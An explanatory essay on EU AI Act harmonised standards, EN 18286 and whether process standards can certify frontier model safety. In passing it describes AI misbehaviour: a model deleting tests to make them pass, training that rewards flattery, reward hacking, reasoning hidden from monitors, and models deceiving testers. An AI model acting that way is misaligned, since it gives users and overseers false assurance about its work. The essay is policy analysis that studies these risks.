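# Can fixed technical standards certify the safety of frontier AI models?

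## How a technical standard comes to count as proof of legal compliance

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements, test methods or procedures for repeated use. Most standards are voluntary, but in the European Union some carry legal weight. If a company follows one of these, the authorities must start by assuming that it has met the corresponding legal duty. The EU developed this method for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and now applies it to artificial intelligence through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that governs AI systems according to their uses and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities.

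Suppose a provider (the Act's word for the company that develops an AI product and puts it on the market) is ready to release a new frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The provider can prove, with its procedures, records and named staff, that it follows a European standard on managing the quality of AI systems. An official reviews this evidence to decide whether the new model is safe. How much it helps her decide depends on where the standard got its legal force and which duties it covers.

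### From a legal duty to a cited standard

Since 1985, legislators writing EU product law have set "essential requirements", which state what a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described this arrangement in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry into how AI standards are developed. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the AI Act's design to product safety rules rather than to earlier digital laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

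Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Its provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and documentation, inform users, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are broad; Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

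The Commission formally asks the European standards organisations to supply the detail. For AI, it sent a request in 2023 to two of them, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and in 2025 it replaced that request with one that matches the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards to cover, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, robustness and conformity assessment. A European standard written in response to such a request, in support of an EU law, is called a harmonised standard.

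A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, has been drafting the standards since June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies and settle the text by consensus. European Commission officials, seven at the time of the reply to the Ombudsman, attend as observers and advisers without a vote. They can press for changes, though. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and raised problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Still, the Commission calls standardisation a private activity and accepts that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the procedure is sound and the text fits the law. The committee therefore largely decides what counts as, for example, an adequate test of robustness.

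When a standard is finished, the Commission assesses it against the Act and the request. Under the Commission's checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should preferably cover the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources, which is hard to reconcile with any standard about how a company organises itself. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only this step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect.

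People who work with these rules often miss the last step, the Commission's citation of the standard. Adam Leon Smith opens *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* by telling readers that they are wrong if they think harmonised standards provide the presumption of conformity. The first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, shows why the citation matters. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. During the three months in between, following every clause gave a company no presumption of conformity.

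A member state or the European Parliament can challenge a citation by formally objecting that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements. The Commission must then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Ombudsman closed her inquiry in November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she judged that the standards get a meaningful review of their substance before approval, though she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her findings are reassuring about the documents, but the Commission reviews a text, often before the products that will rely on it exist, and no one examines a particular AI system at any stage of the process.

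### What the presumption gives the provider, and what it leaves open

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman overstated the effect by describing such companies as "automatically deemed compliant". Suppose a standard lists the events that a hiring tool must log, and the provider logs them. An authority that thinks the logs record too little can still act, but it has to show that they fall short. Without the standard, the provider would have to persuade the authority that its own choice of events was good enough.

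Harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. Each cited standard comes with an annex that shows which articles of the Act its clauses cover. Following a standard on logging, for example, creates no presumption that a provider's training data are adequate. The wording leaves at least one point unclear. Article 40(1) names the section of the Act that contains Articles 8 to 15, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, in the next section. A 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to presumption for both sections, which suggests that legislators meant to include that duty.

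A certificate is something else. It is a document in which an assessor attests that a product or an organisation meets stated requirements, and in EU product law the assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A company can have a certificate without the presumption. Auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission examined that standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17, because it rests on a different idea of risk and serves a different purpose. (The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's science service, explains the mismatch: existing international standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals.)

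More commonly, a company has the presumption, and full legal compliance, without a certificate. Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. For seven of the eight areas of use on the Act's list, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system and, as the German engineering association VDE notes, no notified body takes part. The remaining area is biometrics, such as face recognition. There, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, but one that has not must generally go to the notified body. Machines, medical devices and other regulated products keep the assessment procedure of their own law. Where that law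 lets a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says that to do so the manufacturer must also have applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

In these cases, following a standard can mean that fewer outsiders examine the product. That makes sense, because a clear standard leaves less for an outsider to judge. But it also means the presumption should be read as a rule about who has to prove what, not as an independent finding that a system is safe.

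### Two tracks in one Act

The requests, drafts and assessments described so far concern high-risk AI systems. A frontier model by itself is a general-purpose AI model, not a high-risk system. Most frontier models are in the Act's category for the most capable of these, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models at large. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists its main duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Article 55 (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave); assess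 and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The evaluation duty is the most relevant to whether fixed standards can certify safety. Evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools", a requirement that presupposes such protocols exist.

Article 40 offers the presumption of conformity for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. As of October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The duties for these models have nevertheless applied since August 2025, without a harmonised standard to support them. The committee is writing standards for high-risk systems, but the rules for those systems begin to apply only in December 2027.

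The tracks do overlap in practice. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a frontier model, the tool is a high-risk system, and the Joint Research Centre expects the coming standards to work for systems that contain such a model. If the same company makes both the model and the tool, the 2026 amendments put both under the Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions. The duties still remain separate, so a standard that covers the screening tool creates no presumption about the model's systemic risks. Similarly, the quality management standard used by the company with the new frontier model supports the high-risk systems it may one day sell, but gives it no presumption for its duties under Article 55.

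### Three ways to comply under Article 55(2)

Article 55(2) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk three ways to show that it meets its duties. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. If it follows a published harmonised standard, it is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. It may instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

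Only the first way, following a code of practice, and the third, using the provider's own method, are open today. The code is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which has its legal basis in Article 56 and has been endorsed by the European Commission. The Commission likens codes to harmonised standards as practical tools for compliance but says that only standards give a presumption of compliance. A company that has signed the code can point to its commitments and to what it has done to meet them, but the Commission has no presumption to overturn if it finds this evidence unconvincing. A provider that takes the third way has more to do, because it must first argue that its method is adequate.

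The harmonised standard for frontier models is therefore still only planned. Article 40(2) directs the Commission to issue standardisation requests for these duties "as applicable", and it is an open question what a standard should contain if one is written.

### Standards for processes and standards for results

It matters whether a standard covers process or performance. A process standard sets out what an organisation must do. For example, it might require a company to keep a register of known risks, name a person responsible for each, and review the list every six months. An auditor can check all of that without examining the product. A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach in a defined test. For example, a bicycle helmet standard might cap the shock that reaches a dummy head after a drop from a set height. The helmet passes or fails on that result, regardless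 of how well the factory is run.

The standards for high-risk AI will probably combine requirements on processes and outcomes, as the Joint Research Centre asked. It also wanted them to cover products and not only organisations. But it conceded that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and said they should mainly make providers show that the ones they chose are appropriate. It took a similar view of robustness and human oversight. This is reasonable because the law covers uses as different as exam grading and border control, and no single error rate would suit them all. It also means that in many cases the company will choose its own threshold and the standard will govern how it justifies that choice.

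### What alignment is, and why its methods keep changing

For a frontier model, the most important result is alignment, which is hard to put into a test. Alignment differs from capability: it means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. Suppose a programmer tells a model to make a failing set of software tests pass. The model could repair the fault or delete the tests. Both satisfy the literal instruction, and a more capable model may find more ways to satisfy it without repairing the fault. Developers cannot simply write a rule against each of these, because a model's behaviour emerges from training and is not programmed line by line. Nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers well enough to say in general what it will do.

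Training methods have changed several times within a few years. Developers first had people compare a model's answers, then trained the model to produce the kind that people preferred. This made models far more helpful, but it also rewarded answers that flatter people or merely sound right, because people prefer those too. Developers then had AI systems do some of the grading, against written principles. Later they put much more weight on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming, where a model can earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each change dealt with some failures but made others more likely, so a test designed around the old failures could easily miss the new ones.

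The methods for checking alignment are just as unsettled. Evaluators put models in staged situations, read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and look for warning signs in the models' internal activity. None of these methods is as established as the drop test is for helmets, and each depends on features of current models that developers may change. For example, a check that relies on written reasoning loses most of its value if the next model can do the same reasoning without writing it down.

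## The view that standards can work by fixing the process

Tests of alignment go out of date quickly, so a standard might do better to leave the test open and instead fix who has to test, what they must record, and which product changes require retesting. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*.

The case for this view starts with what would happen without standards. The AI Act states the results a provider must achieve but not how to achieve them, so every provider would have to devise its own proof, and every assessor would have to work through evidence that looked different each time. Suppose three companies sell hiring tools and each must show an appropriate level of accuracy. One counts how often its tool agreed with past hiring decisions, another compares its tool with a panel of recruiters, and the third surveys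 its customers. An official who read all three files couldn't tell which tool was the most accurate. A shared standard would let her compare the tools, though it wouldn't improve any of them.

Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that this is technically difficult. Standards normally assume that independent laboratories get the same result when they follow the same method. AI undermines that assumption in several ways. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and a small shift in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. Providers keep updating models after release. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose being selective about what a standard fixes.

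### What the standard would fix and what it would leave open

On this view, there would be two kinds of standards document. General standards, which apply to AI in every sector, would set duties, families of test methods and the form of the evidence. Sector profiles would add the pass marks, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose. For example, a general standard on robustness might define tests for unfamiliar data and for calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A profile for medical triage would use the same tests and add minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that the tool classifies correctly. A profile for railways would set different values, but laboratories could use the same equipment and skills for both.

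Under the general standard, the provider first declares what the system is for, the conditions it will work in and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then lists the hazards, including bad data and deliberate attack, and links each hazard to a control and each control to a check that it works. Where the check is a test, the provider records the data, the metric and the statistical analysis, and reports the result with its uncertainty. The provider uses all of this to build a safety case, which Bisconti and Galisai call an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use, and it must also state the remaining risk.

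After release, the provider monitors the system and keeps logs from which an investigator could reconstruct an incident. It updates the safety case when it retrains the model, when its data sources change or when the operating conditions shift. It must also write down in advance a rule for which changes are significant enough to require a new evaluation. For example, a company might commit before launch to repeat the full evaluation after any retraining, but to run only a short set of checks after an interface change. If a retrained model is ready a week before a sales deadline, the company can't then call the retraining minor without breaking a written rule that an inspector can check.

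For hazards too new for anyone to set a threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose requirements that do not need one. The provider would release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. A team organisationally separate from the developers would try to make the system fail, using a periodically updated library of simulated attacks. The provider might also have to publish which functions it has evaluated, which interactions it has not yet tested, and when it will test them. This last requirement seems especially useful for such an unsettled technology, because it makes a company disclose what it does not yet know.

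### Reproducibility without identical outputs

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests, which seems hard to meet if a model rarely gives the same answer twice. Bisconti and Galisai address this by redefining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. The laboratory first takes a baseline measurement with fixed software versions and fixed seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices). It then varies conditions that would also vary in real use, such as the wording of prompts or the hardware, measures how much the result changes, and reports that spread with the result. The provider supplies a packaged test environment so that outsiders can rerun all the tests.

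Suppose a laboratory draws 1,000 dangerous requests at random from a large pool and the model refuses 970 of them. The standard error of that 97 per cent is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 96 to 98 per cent. If a second laboratory draws its own 1,000 requests and measures 96.5 per cent, it has reproduced the result, even if no two answers match word for word. If the first laboratory then rewords its requests and the refusal rate falls to 85 per cent, chance can't plausibly explain the drop. The refusal rate depends on the wording, and reporting only the 97 per cent would mislead. A standard could prescribe all of these steps without setting a pass mark.

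This improves on demanding identical outputs, and it would expose results that depend on a lucky choice of prompts. But much still depends on which variations the tester chooses. Our laboratory reworded the requests, but it could also have translated them or spread each one over a long conversation, and a model might behave consistently under one change but not another. Even if laboratories agree on a figure, it may not predict what the model does outside the test.

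### Why companies and officials want this

Industry argues for standards more on the basis of legal certainty than of measurement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement of the first standard for the Act, promises companies a clearer way to show conformity and a more common European approach. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described the main users of harmonised standards as private companies that want to know where they stand legally. Standards appeal to such companies because they can learn before launch what evidence will normally be enough. Otherwise, they may find out only when an authority rejects their file.

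Assessors also benefit if every file has the same structure, with an index that links each piece of evidence to a legal provision. They can then check the references without asking the provider to explain its system. Bisconti and Galisai expect this to save time and make different assessors' decisions more consistent. That is plausible, but they support it only with reasoning and report no trial in which assessors used files with and without this structure. CEN and CENELEC also have an interest in this approach because they produce standards.

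### EN 18286, the first standard in force

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first chance to see how much of this appears in an actual standard. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists. *Artificial intelligence* (CEN, 2026), the October 2025 draft that CEN circulated for comment, shows the standard's requirements, though the final wording may differ in places.

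Under the draft, a provider must decide which of its AI systems the quality management system covers, work out which legal requirements apply to them, and write a strategy for complying. Senior managers must set a quality policy and assign responsibilities. Other clauses deal with staff competence, design, verification, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In the general quality standards, "quality" includes what customers expect, but in EN 18286 it means that the system meets the regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider sets its own measurable objectives for meeting those requirements.

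The draft also lists the Act's essential requirements, from risk management to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lets the provider choose how to show that it meets each one. The provider may use a cited harmonised standard, a specification from the Commission, some other standard, or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on a method it developed itself. A company can therefore comply fully with EN 18286 and still use its own robustness test. Bisconti and Galisai wanted standards to end this situation, so their scheme needs the other standards as well.

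Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a set of webinar slides, are clear about these limits. They work for BSI, the British Standards Institution, which sells certification and training. They describe the standard as two layers in one document. One governs the organisation, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and the other follows each AI system from design to retirement, so that the evidence attaches to particular systems. But they also state that EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. When they gave the webinar in July 2026, the standards on risk management, data, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity were all still drafts. (The slides need some care. One of them has every provider or deployer of a high-risk system undergoing a third-party assessment, although Article 43 lets most providers of the listed uses check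 themselves.)

Annex ZA of EN 18286 maps the standard to the Act. Bisconti and Galisai call such a mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity" and want it traceable clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes lawsuits more likely. They also describe independent consultants who scrutinise the mapping, but for the AI standards the Commission has chosen to rely on its own staff. EN 18286 is aimed at Article 17, not at accuracy or robustness, and under the draft's scope clause it is meant only to "support the organization in meeting applicable regulatory requirements".

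CEN-CENELEC described EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, which is closer to the truth than its claim in the same announcement that "this standard changes everything". An inspector who visits a company that follows EN 18286 should find a list of its systems, a named person for each task, records of tests and a procedure for incidents. She can check whether the company did what it planned. To judge whether the plan was good enough, she mostly needs standards that the Commission had not yet cited.

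### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

When a standard fixes duties, the private committee that drafts it also decides how much checking is enough. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The letter said that the drafters must address "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. Process rules involve such choices as much as pass marks do. When a provider must consult the people its system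 affects, for example, somebody has to decide how many to consult and how early.

The European Commission replied that the work needs people with technical and industrial expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the result. It also disputed the claim of dominance. In a questionnaire that the drafting committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Adam Leon Smith counts 17 partner or liaison organisations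 that could comment on the draft in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

So the committee is not closed to outsiders, but the figure of more than half is weak evidence of balance. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so the public can't check who employs the experts. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence in a process that takes years. The EU pays for some participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all their work on standards. But the Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

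The critics have had more success on the question of who may read the standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (case C-588/21 P), decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones that two organisations had requested. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. On that reading, EN 18286 has been open to requests since 14 October 2026, but its earlier drafts were not. The Commission also argued that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

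The judgment doesn't settle that last point, because the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Her decision of 25 November came with suggestions on openness, and two days later *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) made the request public. The Commission may soon be able to do more than encourage openness. It has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, which Adach (2026) welcomes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, and legislators could write duties of openness into that law. For now, the public can ask to read a finished standard but still can't find out who argued for which clause.

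### From AI systems in general to frontier models

Bisconti and Galisai write about AI systems in general, and EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk systems, so applying their argument to frontier models extends it. Article 40 allows this, but only after the Commission has requested and cited a standard for such models.

EN 18286 itself would not be adequate. Naderi and colleagues reviewed it clause by clause for companies that sell no high-risk systems. They estimate that an auditor could assess about 47 per cent of it as written and another 37 per cent after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent, including the compliance strategy, loses its content because the legal duties behind it don't apply. They conclude that such a company can use the standard as a management tool but not to show legal conformity. The percentages don't weight the clauses by importance, and the 16 per cent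 that loses its content is what links the paperwork to the law.

The wider scheme applies better to frontier models. Bisconti and Galisai already include hazards that matter for these models, such as the misuse of tools and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They want logs to record every tool a model uses and with what settings, so that investigators can trace a harmful action. Their rule that an independent team must attack the system would fit the duty of adversarial testing in Article 55, and it would stay useful when the attacks change, unlike a standard that named today's ten best attacks. This is the strongest reason to think a process standard could keep up with frontier models when a fixed test could not.

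The sector profiles are harder to carry over to frontier models because they depend on knowing what a system is for, and a frontier model has no single purpose. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. Hospitals can draw on long experience to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept from a screening method, but no sector has comparable experience for deciding how often a model can be allowed to help someone plan a cyberattack. Somebody would have to write a profile for systemic risks from scratch. Otherwise each company would choose its own limits, and officials could compare the companies' arguments for those limits but couldn't hold them to a common level of safety.

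The scheme's aims of making tests repeatable and keeping them current also conflict. To make tests repeatable, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards might prescribe calibration curves, the parameters used to compute them, and sets of seeds for each run. Those details suit a model that outputs a probability, but are much less informative about an AI agent that spends a day on a programming task and takes thousands of steps. Without such details, two laboratories may no longer be measuring the same thing, but a standard that includes them becomes outdated when the method does. The refreshed library of attacks partly solves this problem, because the library can change while the clause that requires it stays the same. Whoever maintains the library would then decide much of what the standard demands in practice, and would have to answer the same complaints about openness that the drafting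 committee has faced.

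## The view that formal standards should cover only settled matters

A process standard doesn't specify attacks and test methods, so someone has to maintain them. Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) that formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), should write general rules on well-established ("trailing-edge") questions. These bodies should leave the detailed tests for new ("leading-edge") questions to institutions that work faster.

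### What fifty standards experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards because very little public information exists about who proposes, drafts or follows a standard. They chose people who write standards, people in rival organisations, and people in governments and companies who use the results. Their case study was fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

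Researchers had already worked out much about fairness in classifiers, an older kind of AI that sorts things into categories. Under the four-fifths rule, used in the United States, a hiring tool may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most favoured group. If it picks 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool fails the test. The rule doesn't work for a chatbot that gives career advice, because the chatbot has no applicants and selects no one. Its bias lies in how its answers differ from person to person, across millions of conversations on every subject.

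The interviewees described four difficulties, and the most obvious is that standards are slow to develop. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO has quicker procedures, including one for adopting a text that an outside organisation has written, but Roberts and Ziosi judge these still too slow for AI. They also think companies can capture these procedures more easily, because fewer people scrutinise the text.

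Participation is the second difficulty, and attempts to improve it make the first one worse. One interviewee thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five. When committees brought in more people, some newcomers reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed. Several developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Hallensleben (2025) chaired JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, he says these companies are competing so hard that they don't prioritise sending their engineers to committees.

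Standards bodies also settle disagreements on technical grounds, so they are poorly suited to questions of value. One ISO document avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. That gives engineers something to measure, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about what is fair. Equality laws also differ between countries, and one interviewee said a standard built on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

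The last difficulty is that companies rarely adopt international AI standards, apart from a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001. Railway companies need a common standard because trains can't run on rails of different gauges, but a chatbot works well without a standard on bias. Companies therefore need pressure from the law, their customers or concern for their reputation to adopt AI standards.

These findings call for some caution. Roberts and Ziosi say they did not design the case study to be generalisable. They mostly report what "some" or "many" participants thought, so a reader can't tell how widely the experts shared each view. ISO also funded the research, though the conclusion that it should stay away from the newest questions does not flatter it. Fairness also differs from the risks that worry people most about frontier models. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help build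 a biological weapon, so there should be less dispute over values there. But testers may have to keep their questions secret, which is rarely a problem with fairness. The finding about speed probably applies best to frontier models, since it depends on how committees work rather than on the subject.

### Standards above, specifications below

A standard that gives a shipping container's dimensions and required performance is enough to build and test one. Roberts and Ziosi argue that advanced AI needs a second layer, called specifications, beneath its standards. Standards would set rules and processes, and specifications would set detailed technical requirements. For example, a standard might require a company to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, with qualified staff and a written method. The specification would supply the test questions, the number of runs and the scoring.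 When a better test appears, the specification can be replaced without changing the standard.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two other solutions. The first was to let new organisations replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO's attempts largely failed. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, whereas AI companies have much weaker reasons to agree on strict rules that mainly protect other people. The second was for ISO to speed up. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the consensus that gives ISO its reputation and still leave it slower than its rivals. So they want the old organisations to keep the upper layer and form partnerships with newer institutions for the lower one.

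### How far EU practice fits

Hallensleben wrote in January 2025 that work on standards usually starts only when a field has reached some maturity and stability, and that generative AI had not. JTC 21 then had more than 40 work items, none of them on the specifics of generative AI. (He also thought that the abilities of language models might be starting to level off. They have kept rising, which strengthens his point.)

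The Commission has followed a similar course for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, it had requested no standards for them by October 2026 and pointed providers to the Code of Practice instead. The Act allows this, because Article 40 on ai-act-law.eu requires such requests only "as applicable". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, written for the news service MLex, that the Commission wants to try the Code first and base any standards on that experience. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The legislators seem to have expected standards to shape codes as well, since Article 56 of the EU AI Act has the AI Office encourage reviews of codes "in particular in light of emerging standards".

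The Code came from a faster kind of institution than ISO. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants contributed. The process began in July 2024, according to the European Commission, and the finished text appeared a year later, well within ISO's shortest timetable.

The EU has in effect kept formal standards away from the frontier, but it hasn't built the two layers that Roberts and Ziosi describe. They would have a standards body write the general rules for advanced AI now. In the EU, no standards body is writing anything for these models, so the Code has to supply the general rules and much of the detail. Some of the detail added since then addresses questions that aren't new. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment in the Code and adds a checklist for assigning four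 roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A standards committee could have written that checklist, because it draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, which settled how to assign such roles long ago.

### Who would write the specifications

Government institutes look like the most natural authors because they have strong technical staff and no product to sell. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published a benchmark that measures whether a model can replicate itself without human help. But their governments also want AI companies to invest, and Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with formal standards bodies appear weak. The UK institute also answers to a government outside the EU, so the European Commission can't tell it what to test or when to update a test.

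The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs a project called Zero Drafts. NIST gathers views widely, writes a preliminary text, and submits it to the formal standards process. This could save a committee some months at the start, but the committee must still reach consensus.

Industry bodies know the newest models best. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, publishes reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, maintains performance and safety benchmarks. It comes closest to the partnership that Roberts and Ziosi want because it already has a formal liaison with the ISO committee on AI. But members of both bodies would have to pass the tests themselves. Roberts and Ziosi oppose handing the whole task to consortia because companies have little reason to bind themselves strictly,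 and the same objection applies to the lower layer. Even if a standard firmly requires "adequate testing", companies that choose the test questions also decide how hard the test is.

Insurers have a different interest, since they pay when things go wrong. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this makes them suitable sponsors of standards for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. An insurer's customers don't want needless requirements, but a lax standard would cost the insurer money. Property insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires from electrical equipment. In 1995 the laboratory investigated a device that cuts the power when faulty wiring sparks. It published a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999.

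The newest example is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, revises it every quarter, whereas ISO 42001 will probably go about five years between revisions. AIUC-1 is also much more detailed. It prescribes filters that check answers against sources to catch invented facts, a problem ISO 42001 doesn't mention, and it makes certification depend on tests by outsiders. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for the company. Quarterly revisions keep the text recent, but they don't show that the tests in it are good.

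AIUC-1 contains no controls for the companies that make the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures in those models for now, because one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. They would leave catastrophes, such as humans losing control of an AI system, to special institutions with government support. Insurers would therefore have the least money at stake in the systemic risks that Article 55 covers, and the least reason to pay for tests of them.

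### Who decides that a matter is settled

Roberts and Ziosi give no criterion for when a question stops being leading-edge. In ordinary standards work, the participants decide this. According to Hallensleben, experts propose a standard once enough organisations, usually companies, see value in one, and the committee then works until almost everyone agrees. A company that expects to fail a strict test has a reason to keep insisting the science is immature, and a rule of near-unanimity lets a few such companies delay the standard for a long time.

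The Commission can start work on harmonised standards itself by sending a request, which takes part of the decision away from the companies. But it may have its own reasons to wait, such as a drafting committee already behind on the high-risk standards. A published criterion for what counts as settled would help. The Commission could, for instance, treat a test method as settled once independent laboratories get the same results with it and those results have predicted how models behave in use. A company arguing that a method isn't settled would then have to point to failed replications, rather than just say that the field is young.

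A settled question can also become unsettled again, as fairness did. ISO published a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in 2024, after chatbots had become popular, but Roberts and Ziosi doubt how well it applies to chatbots because it doesn't focus on language models. Faulty wiring, by contrast, sparked in much the same way in 1999 as in 1996, so the Underwriters Laboratories standard still fitted the problem when the electrical code began to require the device. Trailing-edge standards for AI would need regular checks that the problem is still the one the committee studied.

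### Whether this leaves out the most dangerous questions

The objection that the most dangerous questions are by definition unsettled goes too far. A thief who copies a frontier model could do enormous harm, and security engineers have long experience of protecting valuable data. For two of the four duties in Article 55, cybersecurity and incident reporting, standards writers can borrow a great deal from other industries. They can borrow much less for evaluating models and mitigating systemic risks, especially when the risk is that a model deceives its testers. A presumption of conformity limited to settled matters would therefore give companies the most certainty about the duties they already understand best.

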